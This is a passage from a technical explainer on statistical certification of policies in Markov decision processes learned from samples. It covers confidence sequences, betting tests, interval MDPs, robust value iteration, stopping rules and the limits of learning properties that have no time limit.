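The loop needs exactly this property. If the sequence contains p at all times with probability 1 − δ, then with at least that probability it contains p when the designer stops. Conversely, suppose the sequence contains p with probability at least 1 − δ under every stopping rule. One such rule is to stop at the first miss. Nobody could follow it without knowing p, but it is a mathematically valid stopping rule, so the probability that the sequence ever misses p is at most δ.

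Confidence sequences date from a 1967 paper by Darling and Robbins. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, constructed ones whose widths go to zero and whose guarantee holds at every finite sample size. Their stitching method applies a union bound to an exponentially spaced grid, then uses an inequality that covers all the moments in between. The best possible width is of order

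√((log log N + log(1/δ)) / N)

*Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that the law of the iterated logarithm rules out anything narrower in the long run, and that a bound that is tighter later must be looser earlier because the same δ covers errors at all times. According to *Mathematics of statistical sequential decision-making* (2024), the methods that reach the optimal rate typically have larger constants and give wider intervals on small samples. For the robot, the constants matter more than the rate, since ln ln N rises only from 1.9 at a thousand samples to 2.6 at a million.

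### Betting against a wrong probability

Another way to build a confidence sequence is to test every candidate value q for the unknown probability and keep the values that are not rejected. To test q, the designer starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each new sample at odds that would be fair if the true probability were q. If q is true, the expected stake stays at 1, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The designer can therefore reject q whenever the stake reaches 20, with an error probability of at most 5%.

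Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, developed the betting approach for averages of bounded quantities. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of this approach. In general, betting sequences have no closed formula and need the whole sample history at each update. Kueffner and colleagues avoid this by using likelihood ratios, which suit transitions because each sample either leads to the successor s′ or does not.

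Let u be the designer's forecast, from earlier samples only, of the chance that the next transition leads to s′. The stake is multiplied by u/q if it does and by (1 − u)/(1 − q) if it does not. When q is the true probability, the average multiplier is

q · u/q + (1 − q) · (1 − u)/(1 − q) = u + (1 − u) = 1

so the bet is fair and Ville's inequality applies. The surviving values of q always form an interval around the observed frequency, and a computer finds its ends by repeated halving.

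A Beta forecast with a uniform prior predicts a pass with probability (k + 1)/(N + 2) after k passes in N attempts, which is never 0 or 1. The observed frequency k/N is a simpler forecast, but it gives a fall probability 0 after an unbroken series of passes, and the first fall then reduces the stake to zero permanently.

For a corridor cell with 990 passes in 1,000 attempts, the Beta forecast gives the interval [0.969, 0.998], compared with [0.977, 0.997] from Clopper–Pearson with a single planned look. The floor drops from 0.80 to 0.73 for the whole corridor and from 0.85 to 0.83 for the bridge, but the designer can check the data after every sample and stop at any time without invalidating the guarantee.

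### Bounding the next value directly

Solving an MDP requires only a lower bound on the expected value of the next state at each state–action pair, not an interval for each transition probability. This expected value is Σ P(r)·V(r), where V(r) is the value of successor r. Kueffner and colleagues build a test for it, which they call the value test.

It places the same kind of bet against a whole candidate distribution Q, and multiplies the stake by the forecast probability of the observed successor divided by Q's probability for it. The surviving distributions form a set around the observed frequencies, and Ville's inequality guarantees that this set always contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. The designer then needs the member of the set with the lowest expected value. If n(r) is the number of times successor r has occurred, and every successor has occurred at least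 once, this distribution gives r a probability proportional to

n(r) / (η + V(r))

where a single number η determines how far it departs from the frequencies. A smaller η shifts more probability towards successors with low values. A computer finds by repeated halving the η at which the distribution sits on the edge of the set. If some successors have not occurred yet, any leftover probability goes to the one among them with the lowest value.

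The value test avoids splitting a pair's error share among its successors. In the earlier case of ten successors, each observed in 100 of 1,000 samples, with uniform priors throughout, suppose five successors are dangerous. Separate Beta intervals allow their combined probability to rise from 0.5 to 0.70, whereas the value test allows 0.61. If only one is dangerous, the separate intervals are tighter, allowing 0.15 where the value test allows 0.18. The guarantee covers all value functions V at once, which is necessary because V changes during the computation.

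These tools also change the order in which the designer divides δ. The old loop divides it among rounds and then among pairs, whereas Kueffner and colleagues divide it among pairs first and run a confidence sequence for each pair. The bounds are then valid after every sample, so the program can update its values continuously and use them to choose where to sample next.

### What the experiments measured

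Kueffner and colleagues first compared the methods on single distributions with 2, 5, 10 or 50 successors and four shapes. For each class they generated 20 distributions and 40 sets of successor values, drew 100,000 samples per distribution, and recorded the average gap between the upper and lower bounds at 90% confidence. The value test always had one of the smallest average gaps, sometimes smaller than that of Clopper–Pearson intervals guaranteed to hold at only one sample size.

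The main experiment used MDPs from a community set and from the PRISM benchmark suite, a standard collection of probabilistic models. The paper lists 15 models, but it compares 20 methods and counts 320 combinations of model and method, which would require 16 models. Each method sampled until its bounds were close enough, with a limit of 120 seconds per run, and the paper reports the average over ten repetitions.

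The score compares a method's sample count on each model with that of the best method on that model, then takes the geometric mean of these ratios over all models. A score of 1 would mean that a method was best everywhere. A timeout counts as twice the worst method's result, and all counts below 100 samples count as equal. The table gives a selection:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Value test | 1.3 |
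| Beta test | 1.5 |
| Stitched Hoeffding sequence | 2.2 |
| Hoeffding, squared spending, look after every sample | 3.3 |
| Loop, squared spending, Clopper–Pearson | 5.9 |
| Loop, squared spending, Hoeffding | 6.8 |
| Loop, exponential spending, Hoeffding | 22 |
| Reimplemented 2019 method | 50 |

The abstract's claim of 50 times fewer samples matches the last score, which compares the 2019 method with the best method on each model. Compared with the value test alone, the ratio is 50/1.3, or about 38. This ratio also depends on the penalty for timeouts, since the 2019 method timed out on at least four models and the value test on one. Without that one model, the value test's score would be 1.1.

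Only part of the gain comes from better statistics. Among methods that use Hoeffding's bound, switching from exponential to squared spending, along with the matching schedule of rounds, reduces the score from 22 to 6.8. Updating after every sample instead of in rounds reduces it to 3.3. Switching to the value test then reduces it by another factor of about 2.5.

The experiment measured sample counts, not how often the older loops return a false bound. Kueffner and colleagues chose the required precision arbitrarily for each model. For most it was between 0.05 and 0.3, but for one wireless-network model the bounds could lie 0.9 apart, which makes a certificate almost uninformative. They recommend the value test for most purposes, the Beta test where prior knowledge is available, and a simpler betting sequence where samples are very easy to obtain. Their implementation of the value test is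 sometimes numerically unstable, so they round its results in the safe direction.

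## Computing the worst case over every model that fits the data

Once the intervals are valid, the statistical part of the method is finished, and a program computes the robust value from the interval MDP. The program does not have to search the infinitely many models that fit the intervals, because it can compute the worst probabilities one state at a time.

### The robust Bellman equation

The corridor's value came from working backwards from the dock. In general, a state's value is the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. This relation is the Bellman equation. The robust version replaces the average with the lowest average that the uncertainty set permits. For the probability of reaching a goal, Schnitzer and colleagues write it as

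V(s) = 1 if s is a goal state

V(s) = max_a min_P Σ P(s′) · V(s′) otherwise

Here a ranges over the actions available in s, P ranges over the uncertainty set of the pair (s,a), and the sum is over the successors s′. States that cannot reach the goal, such as the stairwell, have value 0. The maximum is over the policy's choice of action, and the minimum is over nature's choice of transition probabilities. To certify a policy that the designer has already fixed, one drops the maximum and uses the policy's action.

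Because V appears on both sides of the equation, a program solves it by repetition, using robust value iteration. It starts with V₀ = 1 in the goal and 0 everywhere else, puts V₀ into the right-hand side to get V₁, and repeats. After k rounds, V_k(s) is the worst-case probability of reaching the goal from s within k steps, which is the final answer for a property with a time limit of k steps. Without a time limit, V_k rises towards the robust value and never exceeds it, so stopping early still gives a valid lower bound, apart from rounding errors.

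### Nature's best reply

Each update contains a small problem for nature. It must choose probabilities that lie within the intervals, sum to 1, and make the average value of the next state as low as possible. The solution that Givan, Leach and Dean published in 2000 needs only sorting. Suilen and colleagues set it out in these steps:

1. Give every successor its lower bound.
2. Subtract the sum of the lower bounds from 1 to get the probability that remains.
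3. Go through the successors from the lowest value to the highest and raise each one to its upper bound until the remainder runs out. The successor at which it runs out gets whatever is left, and those after it stay at their lower bounds.

Suppose the robot's building had a junction that leads to the stairwell, a side hall or the next cell, with these values and intervals:

| Successor | Value | Interval | Nature's choice | Most favorable choice |
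|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairwell | 0 | [0.05, 0.15] | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Side hall | 0.6 | [0.10, 0.40] | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Next cell | 0.9 | [0.50, 0.80] | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The lower bounds sum to 0.65, which leaves 0.35 of the probability to assign. The stairwell gets 0.10, which brings it to its upper bound. The side hall could get another 0.30, but only 0.25 remains, so its probability is 0.35. The next cell stays at its lower bound of 0.50. The junction's robust value is 0.15 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.50 × 0.9 = 0.66. Going through the successors in the opposite order gives the most favorable distribution, with a value of 0.81.

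The result is the minimum. Lowering the average further would mean moving probability from a successor with a higher value to one with a lower value. No such move is possible, because every successor before the point where the remainder ran out is already at its upper bound and every successor after it is at its lower bound. The program has to sort the successors again in each round because their order may change as the values do.

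All probabilities except at most one therefore lie at an end of their interval. Such a distribution is a corner of the uncertainty set. Some methods list all the corners, but their number can grow exponentially. In an example from Bahmani and colleagues, an action with 21 successors, each with the interval [1/42, 3/42], has 3,879,876 corners, while the method above only has to sort 21 numbers. (Their printed intervals have a smaller denominator, with which the corner probabilities would sum to more than 1.)

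Sorting the successors by value also works for the L1 ball. Nature adds half the radius to the probability of the lowest-value successor and takes the same amount away from the others, starting with the highest-value one.

### Why one state at a time is enough

The program can minimise separately at each state–action pair only if nature's choice at one pair does not restrict its choice at another, a property called (s,a)-rectangularity. Intervals learned from samples have this property because each pair has its own counts and intervals.

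The assumption makes the result more pessimistic when the true probabilities depend on each other. Suppose the robot must pass two gates. It gets through the first if a fan is running and through the second if the fan is off. At each gate, the fan is running with the same unknown probability w, which is between 0.3 and 0.7. The chance of passing both gates is w(1 − w), which is at least 0.21. An interval MDP has a separate interval for each gate, so in the worst case both pass probabilities are 0.3, and the robust value is 0.09.

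The worst-case bound is also more pessimistic when nothing links the probabilities. If each of the corridor's ten cells has its own interval, the worst-case model can have all ten pass probabilities at the bottom of their intervals at once. This is very unlikely given the data, because ten independent estimates would all have to be too high by the largest margin the method allows.

The problem becomes much harder without the assumption that uncertainty in one state is independent of uncertainty in the others. Suilen and colleagues report that, for rewards that count less the later they arrive, even evaluating a given policy is NP-hard when the uncertainty set links different states. No efficient algorithm therefore exists unless P = NP. The best policy may also need to randomise and remember the past. For these reasons, methods that use known links between probabilities usually solve a simplified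 problem.

### Fixed and changing nature

The transition probabilities in the robot's building are fixed. In the robust Bellman equation, however, nature can choose a different distribution each time the robot visits a cell. Suilen and colleagues call the first case static uncertainty and the second dynamic uncertainty.

A changing nature can do everything a fixed one can, so the robust value computed against it is always a valid floor for a fixed environment. In the corridor the two give the same value, because the robot never visits a cell twice. They also agree in models with loops if the policy looks only at the current state, the goal has no time limit, and the uncertainty is rectangular:

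1. Let V be the limit of robust value iteration for the policy. No environment, fixed or changing, gives the policy a lower probability of success than V.
2. At each state, pick a distribution that attains the minimum in the equation, and use it on every visit. This gives one fixed environment, and V solves its ordinary Bellman equation.
3. The probability of reaching the goal in a fixed environment is the smallest non-negative solution of that equation, so it is at most V. By step 1 it is also at least V.

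The worst case is therefore a single fixed environment. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) proves the corresponding result for the best policy and covers both expected total rewards and the chance of reaching a goal.

The two versions can differ when there is a time limit. Suppose the robot can return to a junction with two routes to the dock. One always takes two steps, and the other reaches the dock in one step with probability 0.5. With two steps left, nature does more harm by sending the robot down the risky route. With one step left, it does more harm by sending the robot down the slow route, which can no longer reach the dock in time. A fixed environment has to use the same probabilities on both visits, so it may do less harm. The same can happen when the policy remembers the past, because a state's value then depends on what the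 policy remembers. In both cases the floor remains valid but may be lower than necessary.

### Certifying a policy, choosing one and bracketing the optimum

A designer can ask for three different numbers:

- **The robust value of a given policy.** The policy fixes the actions, so only nature has choices to make.
- **The best robust value.** The program maximises over actions and minimises over nature's choices, which also gives the policy with the best floor.
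- **The optimistic bound.** The program maximises over both, as if nature were helping the policy.

If the intervals contain the true transition probabilities, the highest success probability any policy can achieve lies between the best robust value and the optimistic bound.

*Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2016) uses the same model with no opponent. The policy picks both the action and the distribution, so the maximum value is the optimistic bound. When each state has only one action, the minimum value is the robust value of a fixed policy.

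With the robot's Hoeffding intervals at 1,000 samples per state-action pair, working backwards gives a robust value of 0.935 in the tenth cell, 0.874 in the ninth, 0.667 in the fifth and 0.51 in the first. The bridge has a robust value of 0.825 and an optimistic bound of 0.935. The corridor's optimistic bound is 1 because the cells' intervals extend to 1.

The robust policy takes the bridge, so the robot fails on about 24 more trips in every 1,000 than it would in the corridor. The certificate is still correct, because the bridge's true value of 0.88 is above 0.825. The optimum lies between 0.825 and 1. The data do not rule out the corridor as the better route, because its upper bound is higher than the bridge's lower bound.

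A designer can keep every action that meets a required worst-case probability of success, instead of picking one policy. Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, do this for a robot that can reach its goal with one fast, risky action or two slower, safer ones. With an interval half-width of 0.1 and a required probability of 0.65, only the fast action qualifies. Both options qualify if the half-width drops to 0.05 or the required probability drops to 0.6. In the two-route building, a required probability of 0.5 would allow both routes, and 0.8 would allow only the bridge.

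Policy iteration, an alternative to value iteration, computes these numbers by alternating between evaluating a policy and improving it. Suilen and colleagues say that it seems to be the preferred method for robust problems, because it solves nature's problem less often, but they know of no extensive experiment that confirms this. Bahmani and colleagues apply the improvement step to nature's choices instead. They describe the resulting method as exact but slightly slower than their value iteration.

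### When to stop

Without a time limit, value iteration may need infinitely many rounds, so a program needs a stopping rule. The usual one is to stop when the values hardly change from one round to the next. Haddad and Monmege point out that this gives no guarantee about the remaining error.

A robot keeps trying a jammed door that opens with probability 10⁻⁷ on each try. It will get through eventually, so its value is 1. After one round the computed value is 10⁻⁷. A program that stops when the values change by less than 10⁻⁶ would then report 10⁻⁷, which is a valid lower bound but too far below 1 to be useful.

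When the goal is to avoid something forever, the same error produces a false certificate. Suppose a robot patrols without end and, in the worst case its intervals allow, falls with probability 10⁻⁷ per step. In that case it will certainly fall at some point, so the robust value of never falling is 0. The program iterates upward toward the probability of a fall, stops at 10⁻⁷, and subtracts this from 1, which gives a lower bound of 0.9999999 on the probability of never falling.

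To solve this, the program computes a second sequence that starts at 1 and approaches the value from above. The value always lies between the two sequences, so the program can stop when they are close enough. Haddad and Monmege call this interval iteration. The interval is the gap between the two bounds and is unrelated to the confidence intervals.

The upper sequence can get stuck. Suppose the robot's first cell has a waiting bay next to it, and the robot can drive to the bay and back as often as it likes. The cell and the bay then form an end component, and both start with an upper bound of 1. In each round, driving to the bay appears to be the best action in the cell because the bay's bound is 1, and the bay's bound stays at 1 because it leads back to the cell. The upper bound therefore stays at 1 forever, while the lower bound stops at 0.825. The Bellman equation has more than one solution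 here, and the two sequences converge to different ones.

There are two ways to repair this:

- **Collapsing** merges the cell and the bay into one state and removes the actions that only move between them. The remaining actions are to drive on and to take the bridge, so the upper bound falls to 0.825.
- **Deflating** leaves the model as it is, but lowers the upper bound of every state in the component to that of the best action that leaves it.

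The end component also causes a problem when the designer extracts the policy. Waiting and taking the bridge both appear to have value 0.825, because the robot can still take the bridge after waiting. A program that breaks the tie in favor of waiting produces a policy that never reaches the dock. One safeguard is to compute the robust value of the extracted policy, which would be 0 here.

Haddad and Monmege also bound how quickly the two sequences converge in an ordinary MDP after collapsing. Suppose the smallest non-zero probability is η and the system can reach a final state within I steps under any policy. Then the chance that it has not reached one after nI steps is at most (1 − η^I)ⁿ, and the gap between the bounds is no larger. With η = 0.1 and I = 5, this guarantees a gap below 10⁻⁶ only after about 7 million rounds. Far fewer rounds are usually enough in practice, but *Sound Value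 Iteration* (2018) reports a small MDP on which two widely used tools, PRISM and Storm, each needed roughly 300,000 rounds of interval iteration.

### Stopping safely when nature is an opponent

Collapsing an end component assumes that the policy alone determines whether the system stays in it. With intervals, this holds if every possible successor has a lower bound above 0, so that nature cannot remove any transitions. Meggendorfer and colleagues call this the constant-support assumption. If a lower bound is 0, nature can set that probability to 0 and trap the system in part of the component. States in the same component can then have different values, so merging them would be wrong.

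The Hoeffding intervals for the robot violate the assumption because the interval for falling in a corridor cell, [0, 0.065], includes 0. Schnitzer and colleagues replace the 0 with a very small positive number when the designer knows that a fall is possible. This doesn't change the floor, which is computed with nature choosing the upper end of the interval.

Under this assumption, Meggendorfer and colleagues collapse the end components, use nature's best reply in each update of both sequences, and prove that the bounds converge to the same value. Their program finds upper bounds faster with optimistic value iteration, which guesses an upper bound slightly above the current lower bound and applies one update. If no state's value rises, the guess is a valid upper bound. Without the assumption, they have a sound method for maximising the probability of reaching a goal, but for some other objectives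 the program may have to check exponentially many sets of possible successors.

They compared their program with PRISM on four models with added intervals. Their program computed both bounds to a precision of 10⁻⁶, while PRISM stopped when its values hardly changed:

| Model | States | Both bounds | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| firewire | 46,878 | 78 s | 111 s |
| frozenlake | 22,500 | 52 s | 25 s |
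| lake_swarm | 20,736 | 60 s | 68 s |
| brp | 217,155 | 88 s | 40 s |

The guarantee at most about doubled the running time here, and the program was faster than PRISM on two models. PRISM's results agreed with the program's on these models, so PRISM's stopping rule caused no visible errors.

The gain over methods that list the corners was much larger. On long-run average rewards, an earlier program that lists them ran out of memory or exceeded the 15-minute limit on models that the new one solved in at most 12 seconds. Part of the difference may be because the earlier program is written in Python and the new one in Java.

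Rounding can still push a computed bound past the true value. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) addresses this with machine-checked proofs, but it covers MDPs with exact probabilities rather than intervals.

### Tools

PRISM accepts interval MDPs directly, with an interval such as [0.8,0.9] written in place of a probability. The query `Pmaxmin=? [ F "goal" ]` returns the best robust value for reaching the goal, and `Pmaxmax` returns the optimistic bound. According to PRISM's *Uncertain Models* page, PRISM also handles linear temporal logic formulas and expected rewards. Meggendorfer and colleagues note that PRISM requires constant support and does not guarantee precision for interval models.

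Storm also supports basic checking of interval MDPs. Suilen and colleagues (2024) describe PRISM's support as slightly more advanced and Storm as stronger on models whose probabilities are formulas with unknown parameters.

Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024) present IntervalMDP.jl, a Julia package that runs on CPUs and GPUs. It supports reaching a goal, with or without a time limit, and discounted rewards. They tested it on 35 models with a limit of 200 steps, so they did not need a rule for when to stop. On the largest model, it took 372 seconds on a CPU and 30 seconds on a GPU, while PRISM took 1,235 seconds. Without a time limit, the package stops when the largest change falls below a tolerance set by the user, so it has the problem described above for the patrolling robot.

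Mathiesen and colleagues also found that their package needed less memory than PRISM on every model, but when Meggendorfer and colleagues tried it on the four models in the table, it ran out of memory while loading each one. They suspect this is because it stores every transition explicitly, whereas PRISM reads a compact description. They draw no conclusions about the package's speed.

*IMPaCT* (2024), a tool for designing controllers for large stochastic systems, computes both sequences for properties without a time limit, which doubles the work per round compared with ordinary value iteration.

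## Properties without a time limit and transitions never seen

With a time limit of k steps, an event with probability x per step happens with probability at most kx, so overlooking it causes only a small error when x is small. Without a time limit, the event has unlimited chances to happen. A policy's value can then depend on whether a transition exists at all, and a finite number of samples may not be enough to tell.

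### A coin that has only shown tails

Kueffner and colleagues give the example of tossing a coin until it shows heads. If heads has any positive probability, the coin will eventually show heads with probability 1. If both sides are tails, the probability is 0.

If the first 10,000 tosses are all tails, the Clopper–Pearson interval with δ = 0.05 puts the chance of heads on each toss between 0 and 0.00037. The chance of heads within the next 100 tosses is then at most 3.6%, which is a useful bound. But the chance of ever getting heads is 0 if the chance on each toss is 0, and 1 if it is positive, and the interval allows both. Another million tails would reduce the 3.6% to less than 0.04%, but the chance of ever getting heads could still be 0 or 1.

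The same problem affects the patrolling robot that must never fall. Each safe step is like a toss that shows tails, and however many safe steps the designer records, a fall might still have a tiny probability. Without further assumptions, the only lower bound on the probability of never falling is 0.

### The impossibility theorem

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that the difficulty affects almost all of linear temporal logic (LTL), which has the operators "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". They call a formula finitary if there is a fixed number of steps after which every run has either satisfied or violated it for good. For example, "safe for the next two steps" is finitary, but "eventually at the dock" and "always safe" are not.

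Their theorem concerns algorithms that learn a policy within ε of the best one, with probability at least 1 − δ, in every MDP, using a number of samples that grows at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. Such an algorithm exists for a formula if and only if the formula is finitary. For other formulas, no such algorithm exists even when the learner can sample any state–action pair on demand, use policies with memory and compute without a time limit.

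The proof for "eventually" uses two MDPs. In both, the system stays in its first state with probability 1 − p, whichever of two actions the learner takes. In the first MDP, action A leads to the goal with probability p and action B leads to a dead end with probability p. In the second, A and B are swapped. In each MDP, the best policy reaches the goal with probability 1, and a policy that always takes the wrong action never reaches it.

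1. As long as the system has never left the first state, the data look the same in both MDPs. Whatever policy the learner picks, it has at most a 50% chance of being near-optimal in at least one of them.
2. The system stays in the first state throughout N samples with probability at least (1 − p)^N. In one of the MDPs, the learner therefore fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N.
3. This must not exceed δ, so N ≥ ln(2δ)/ln(1 − p).

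For δ = 0.05, the learner needs at least 2,302 samples if p = 0.001 and at least about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The bound grows without limit as p shrinks, while the numbers of states and actions stay the same. So no sample size that depends only on ε, δ and those two numbers, whether polynomial or not, is enough for every p.

For other formulas, the proof uses runs in which no finite number of steps settles whether the formula holds. An endless sequence of safe steps satisfies "always safe", but after any number of safe steps, one unsafe step would violate it. Yang and colleagues show that every formula outside the finitary class has such a run, which either satisfies or violates the formula. They build a pair of MDPs around that run in which satisfying the formula amounts to reaching the goal. They also ran several published learning algorithms on such MDPs with p between 0.1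 and 0.001, and the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy kept rising as p fell.

The theorem does not rule out certificates, because a certificate need not come within ε of the true value. Yang and colleagues classify the 2019 algorithm of Ashok and colleagues as a "best-effort" method because it reports whatever precision it has reached, which may be none.

### A floor that needs no extra knowledge

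A lower bound on the chance of reaching a goal can be valid even when the support is unknown. Ashok and colleagues take the lower end of each observed transition's interval as its probability. These lower ends sum to less than 1, and the leftover probability might belong to any successor, including one never observed. They therefore give it the value 0 in the lower bound and 1 in the upper bound.

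In their example, an action leads with probability ½ each to the goal or to a dead end. Five samples happen to contain one success and four failures. With an error share of 0.1, the half-width is 0.48, so the lower estimates are 0 for the goal and 0.32 for the dead end. The value of the action is then between 0 and 0.68. After 500 samples, the bounds are typically about 0.45 and 0.55.

The lower bound holds whatever the unseen transitions are, because no successor has a value below 0. To divide the error budget, the designer only needs an upper limit on the number of possible successors, and the number of states always works. However, the bound can be very loose when the system returns to the same state many times.

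Suppose a robot pushes against a sticky door that opens with probability 0.01 on each try and otherwise stays shut. The robot will get through eventually, so the true value is 1. If the observed frequencies equal the probabilities and c is the half-width, the floor L satisfies

L = (0.01 − c) · 1 + (0.99 − c) · L

which gives L = (0.01 − c)/(0.01 + c). At each try, nature can send a leftover probability of 2c to failure, and the robot needs about 100 tries on average. With δ = 0.05 divided among 1,000 possible successors and Ashok and colleagues' one-sided Hoeffding bound, the floor is 0.17 after 100,000 tries, 0.64 after a million and 0.96 after 100 million.

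### Assuming that the support is known

If the designer knows that the door can only open or stay shut, the leftover probability has to go to one of these two outcomes. In the worst case it goes to "still shut", and the robot tries again. The equation becomes L = (0.01 − c) + (0.99 + c) · L, whose solution is L = 1 as long as c is below 0.01. The exact probability of opening no longer matters, and this designer needs no samples, because a door with a fixed positive chance of opening on each try will eventually open with probability 1.

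Kueffner and colleagues consider a known support a slightly stronger assumption than a known smallest probability, because it requires information about every state. But they consider it more realistic when uncertain forces determine an error rate, because an engineer may well know that the error can occur and what it leads to, while finding it hard to say how small the rate might be.

If the assumption is false, the interval MDP does not contain the true environment and δ no longer limits the chance of error. Suppose each push also has a 0.001 chance of burning out the robot's motor. The true value is then 0.01/0.011 ≈ 0.91. A thousand pushes would cause no burnout about 37% of the time, and the designer would then certify a value of 1. More data helps only if the designer checks it for outcomes the model does not allow.

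### Assuming a smallest probability

The alternative is to assume that every transition that can happen has probability at least p_min. Then the absence of a transition from the data becomes evidence that it does not exist. If a state–action pair has a way out of some set of states, n samples of the pair all miss it with probability at most (1 − p_min)^n. Ashok and colleagues require this to be at most δ_T, the error share of a single transition:

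n ≥ ln δ_T / ln(1 − p_min)

With p_min = 0.01 and δ_T = 0.001, this gives 688 samples. For the coin, 688 tails in a row would let the designer conclude that heads is impossible. For the patrolling robot, 688 safe samples of every pair on its route would raise the lower bound on the probability of never falling from 0 to 1. The required number is roughly proportional to 1/p_min, so a designer who cautiously assumes a p_min of one in a million needs about 6.9 million samples per pair.

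The assumption is often reasonable. Kueffner and colleagues mention chemical reactions, for which bounds on the rates are typically known, and models written for PRISM, where one can read a bound off the description. For a physical robot, however, the designer would have to know that no fault is rarer than p_min, even though nobody has seen the rarest faults.

The consequences of a wrong p_min depend on the property. Suppose the designer assumes 0.01, but the patrolling robot falls with probability 0.0001 at one place on its route. With probability 0.93, the 688 samples of that place contain no fall. The designer then certifies that the robot never falls, although it is certain to fall eventually. A wrong p_min affects a lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal much less, because that bound gives every unseen transition the value 0 and uses p_min only to divide δ.

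With p_min, a designer can also turn a black box into a grey box. Kueffner and colleagues suggest using part of the error budget, for example half, to learn the support. For each pair, the designer computes lower bounds on the probabilities of the successors seen so far. Once these sum to at least 1 − p_min, no other successor is possible. This can take many samples. If a pair has two successors with probability ½ each and p_min = 0.01, each Hoeffding bound must lie within 0.005 of the frequency, which takes about 138,000 samples at an error share of 0.001. Relying on the sample count alone takes fewer samples here. A pair has at most 100 successors if each has probability at least 0.01, so after 1,146 samples the chance that any of them is still unseen is at most 100 × 0.99^1146 ≈ 0.001.

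### Assuming that the system settles in a known time

A third kind of assumption limits how long the system takes to show its long-run behavior. Fu and Topcu's 2014 algorithm uses the mixing time, roughly the number of steps after which the system settles into a steady pattern. According to Ashok and colleagues, the algorithm also needs the number of states and the ability to restart from any state, and it returns a policy only after enough visits to every state. Its running time is polynomial in the mixing time, but the mixing time can be exponential in the size of the MDP and is at least as hard to compute as the value the designer wants to know.

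Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, replace it with the ε-recurrence time. With a fixed policy, the system is a Markov chain, and every run eventually enters a set of states that it cannot leave and where it can get from any state to any other. The chain's ε-recurrence time is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of length T visits every state of one such set twice. The MDP's ε-recurrence time is the largest of these times over all policies that choose actions based only on the current state.

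A designer who knows T for a fixed policy can certify it without a model by simulating runs of length T and treating the states each run ends up circulating among as its final behavior. This is wrong for at most a fraction ε of runs on average. Hoeffding's bound limits the sampling error to another ε, so the observed success rate is within 2ε of the true value with probability 1 − δ after ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs. For ε = δ = 0.05, that is 738 runs.

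A designer can calculate an upper bound on T from p_min, but the bound is usually far too large to use. For the robot with two routes, which has 12 states and a smallest probability of 0.01, the formula gives about 9 × 10²⁵ steps when ε = 0.05. The actual recurrence time is about a dozen steps.

Guessing T too low can produce a false certificate. If the patrolling robot falls with probability 0.0001 per step and the designer assumes T = 100, about 99% of runs last 100 steps without a fall and are counted as safe forever. The designer would then certify a lower bound of about 0.89 on the probability of staying safe forever, when the true probability is 0.

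Perez and colleagues choose a policy with an algorithm that samples each pair a fixed number of times. Until a pair has that many samples, the algorithm treats it as a certain success, so the current best policy leads toward it. The final policy is guaranteed to be within 6ε of the best. They tested the algorithm on a small grid world in which an agent must visit two places again and again and avoid a trap. Combining the grid with the property gave 12 states, 4 actions and T = 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, their formula requires about 71 million samples per pair to guarantee only that the policy is within 0.3 of the best. The program took about 40 minutes, and the final policy was optimal in every run they observed, so they suspect that the required number of samples is needlessly large.

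The proof allows for an error in only one successor per pair, and dividing δ among all 12 successors would raise the number of samples to about 97 million. The algorithm estimates each pair only once, from exactly its first 71 million samples, so the criticism by Kueffner and colleagues that this paper and others reuse δ does not seem to apply to it.

### The black-box algorithm of 2019

The algorithm of Ashok and colleagues combines the leftover rule and the exit test. Given an unknown MDP, a goal, p_min and δ, it bounds the maximum probability of reaching the goal. Each round has two phases.

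1. **Simulation.** The program simulates a chosen number of runs from the initial state and counts the transitions. In the first round it picks actions at random. In later rounds it picks actions with the highest upper bound from the previous round. A run ends at the goal, or when it is circling in a set of states that the exit test has declared closed under the actions used there.
2. **Value iteration.** The program freezes the counts and divides this round's error budget, δ/2^i in round i, among all transitions. It allows for up to 1/p_min successors per pair, since there cannot be more. It then resets the bounds to 0 and 1 and updates both, with the leftover probability valued at 0 in the lower bound and 1 in the upper.

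Without the exit test, end components could keep the upper bound at 1 forever. Before deflating a component, the program must check that it has not missed an exit that leads to the goal. It applies the test to every state-action pair that appears to stay inside the component, using the counts from all runs so far. If the component passes and has no known exit, its upper bound drops to 0.

The program limits the number of value-iteration updates per round, because the two bounds may never meet if the estimates are still too wide. The limit grows with each round. If the bounds at the initial state are not within ε of each other at the end of a round, the program starts another round of simulation.

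Ashok and colleagues prove that the user can stop the program at any time and the interval it returns will contain the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, though that interval may be as wide as [0, 1]. They also prove that the program can reach any precision with a suitable choice of simulation numbers, but those numbers are extremely large, and the proof covers only a variant with slightly wider intervals. They leave open whether the program in the main text always converges.

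The printed proof of the first result has a gap. It justifies the exit test with an inequality between p_min and the half-width that is false whenever a pair has two or more successors. Each existing transition goes unseen in n samples with probability at most δ_T, so these misses can at most double the round's error probability. Halving every share repairs the result and raises the number of samples only slightly, because the shares appear inside logarithms.

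### What it achieved

The experiments in the 2019 paper covered 16 combinations of model and property, 11 with MDPs and 5 with games that have a second player. The program ran ten times on each for up to 30 minutes, on one processor core, with 10,000 simulated runs per round. The baseline was an algorithm published in 2014 that builds on delayed Q-learning, which keeps only a fixed number of values for each state–action pair and updates them only after collecting enough samples to be safe in the worst case.

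The table gives the width of the final interval for seven of the MDPs. The last column gives the number of steps the 2014 algorithm would have to simulate before its first update.

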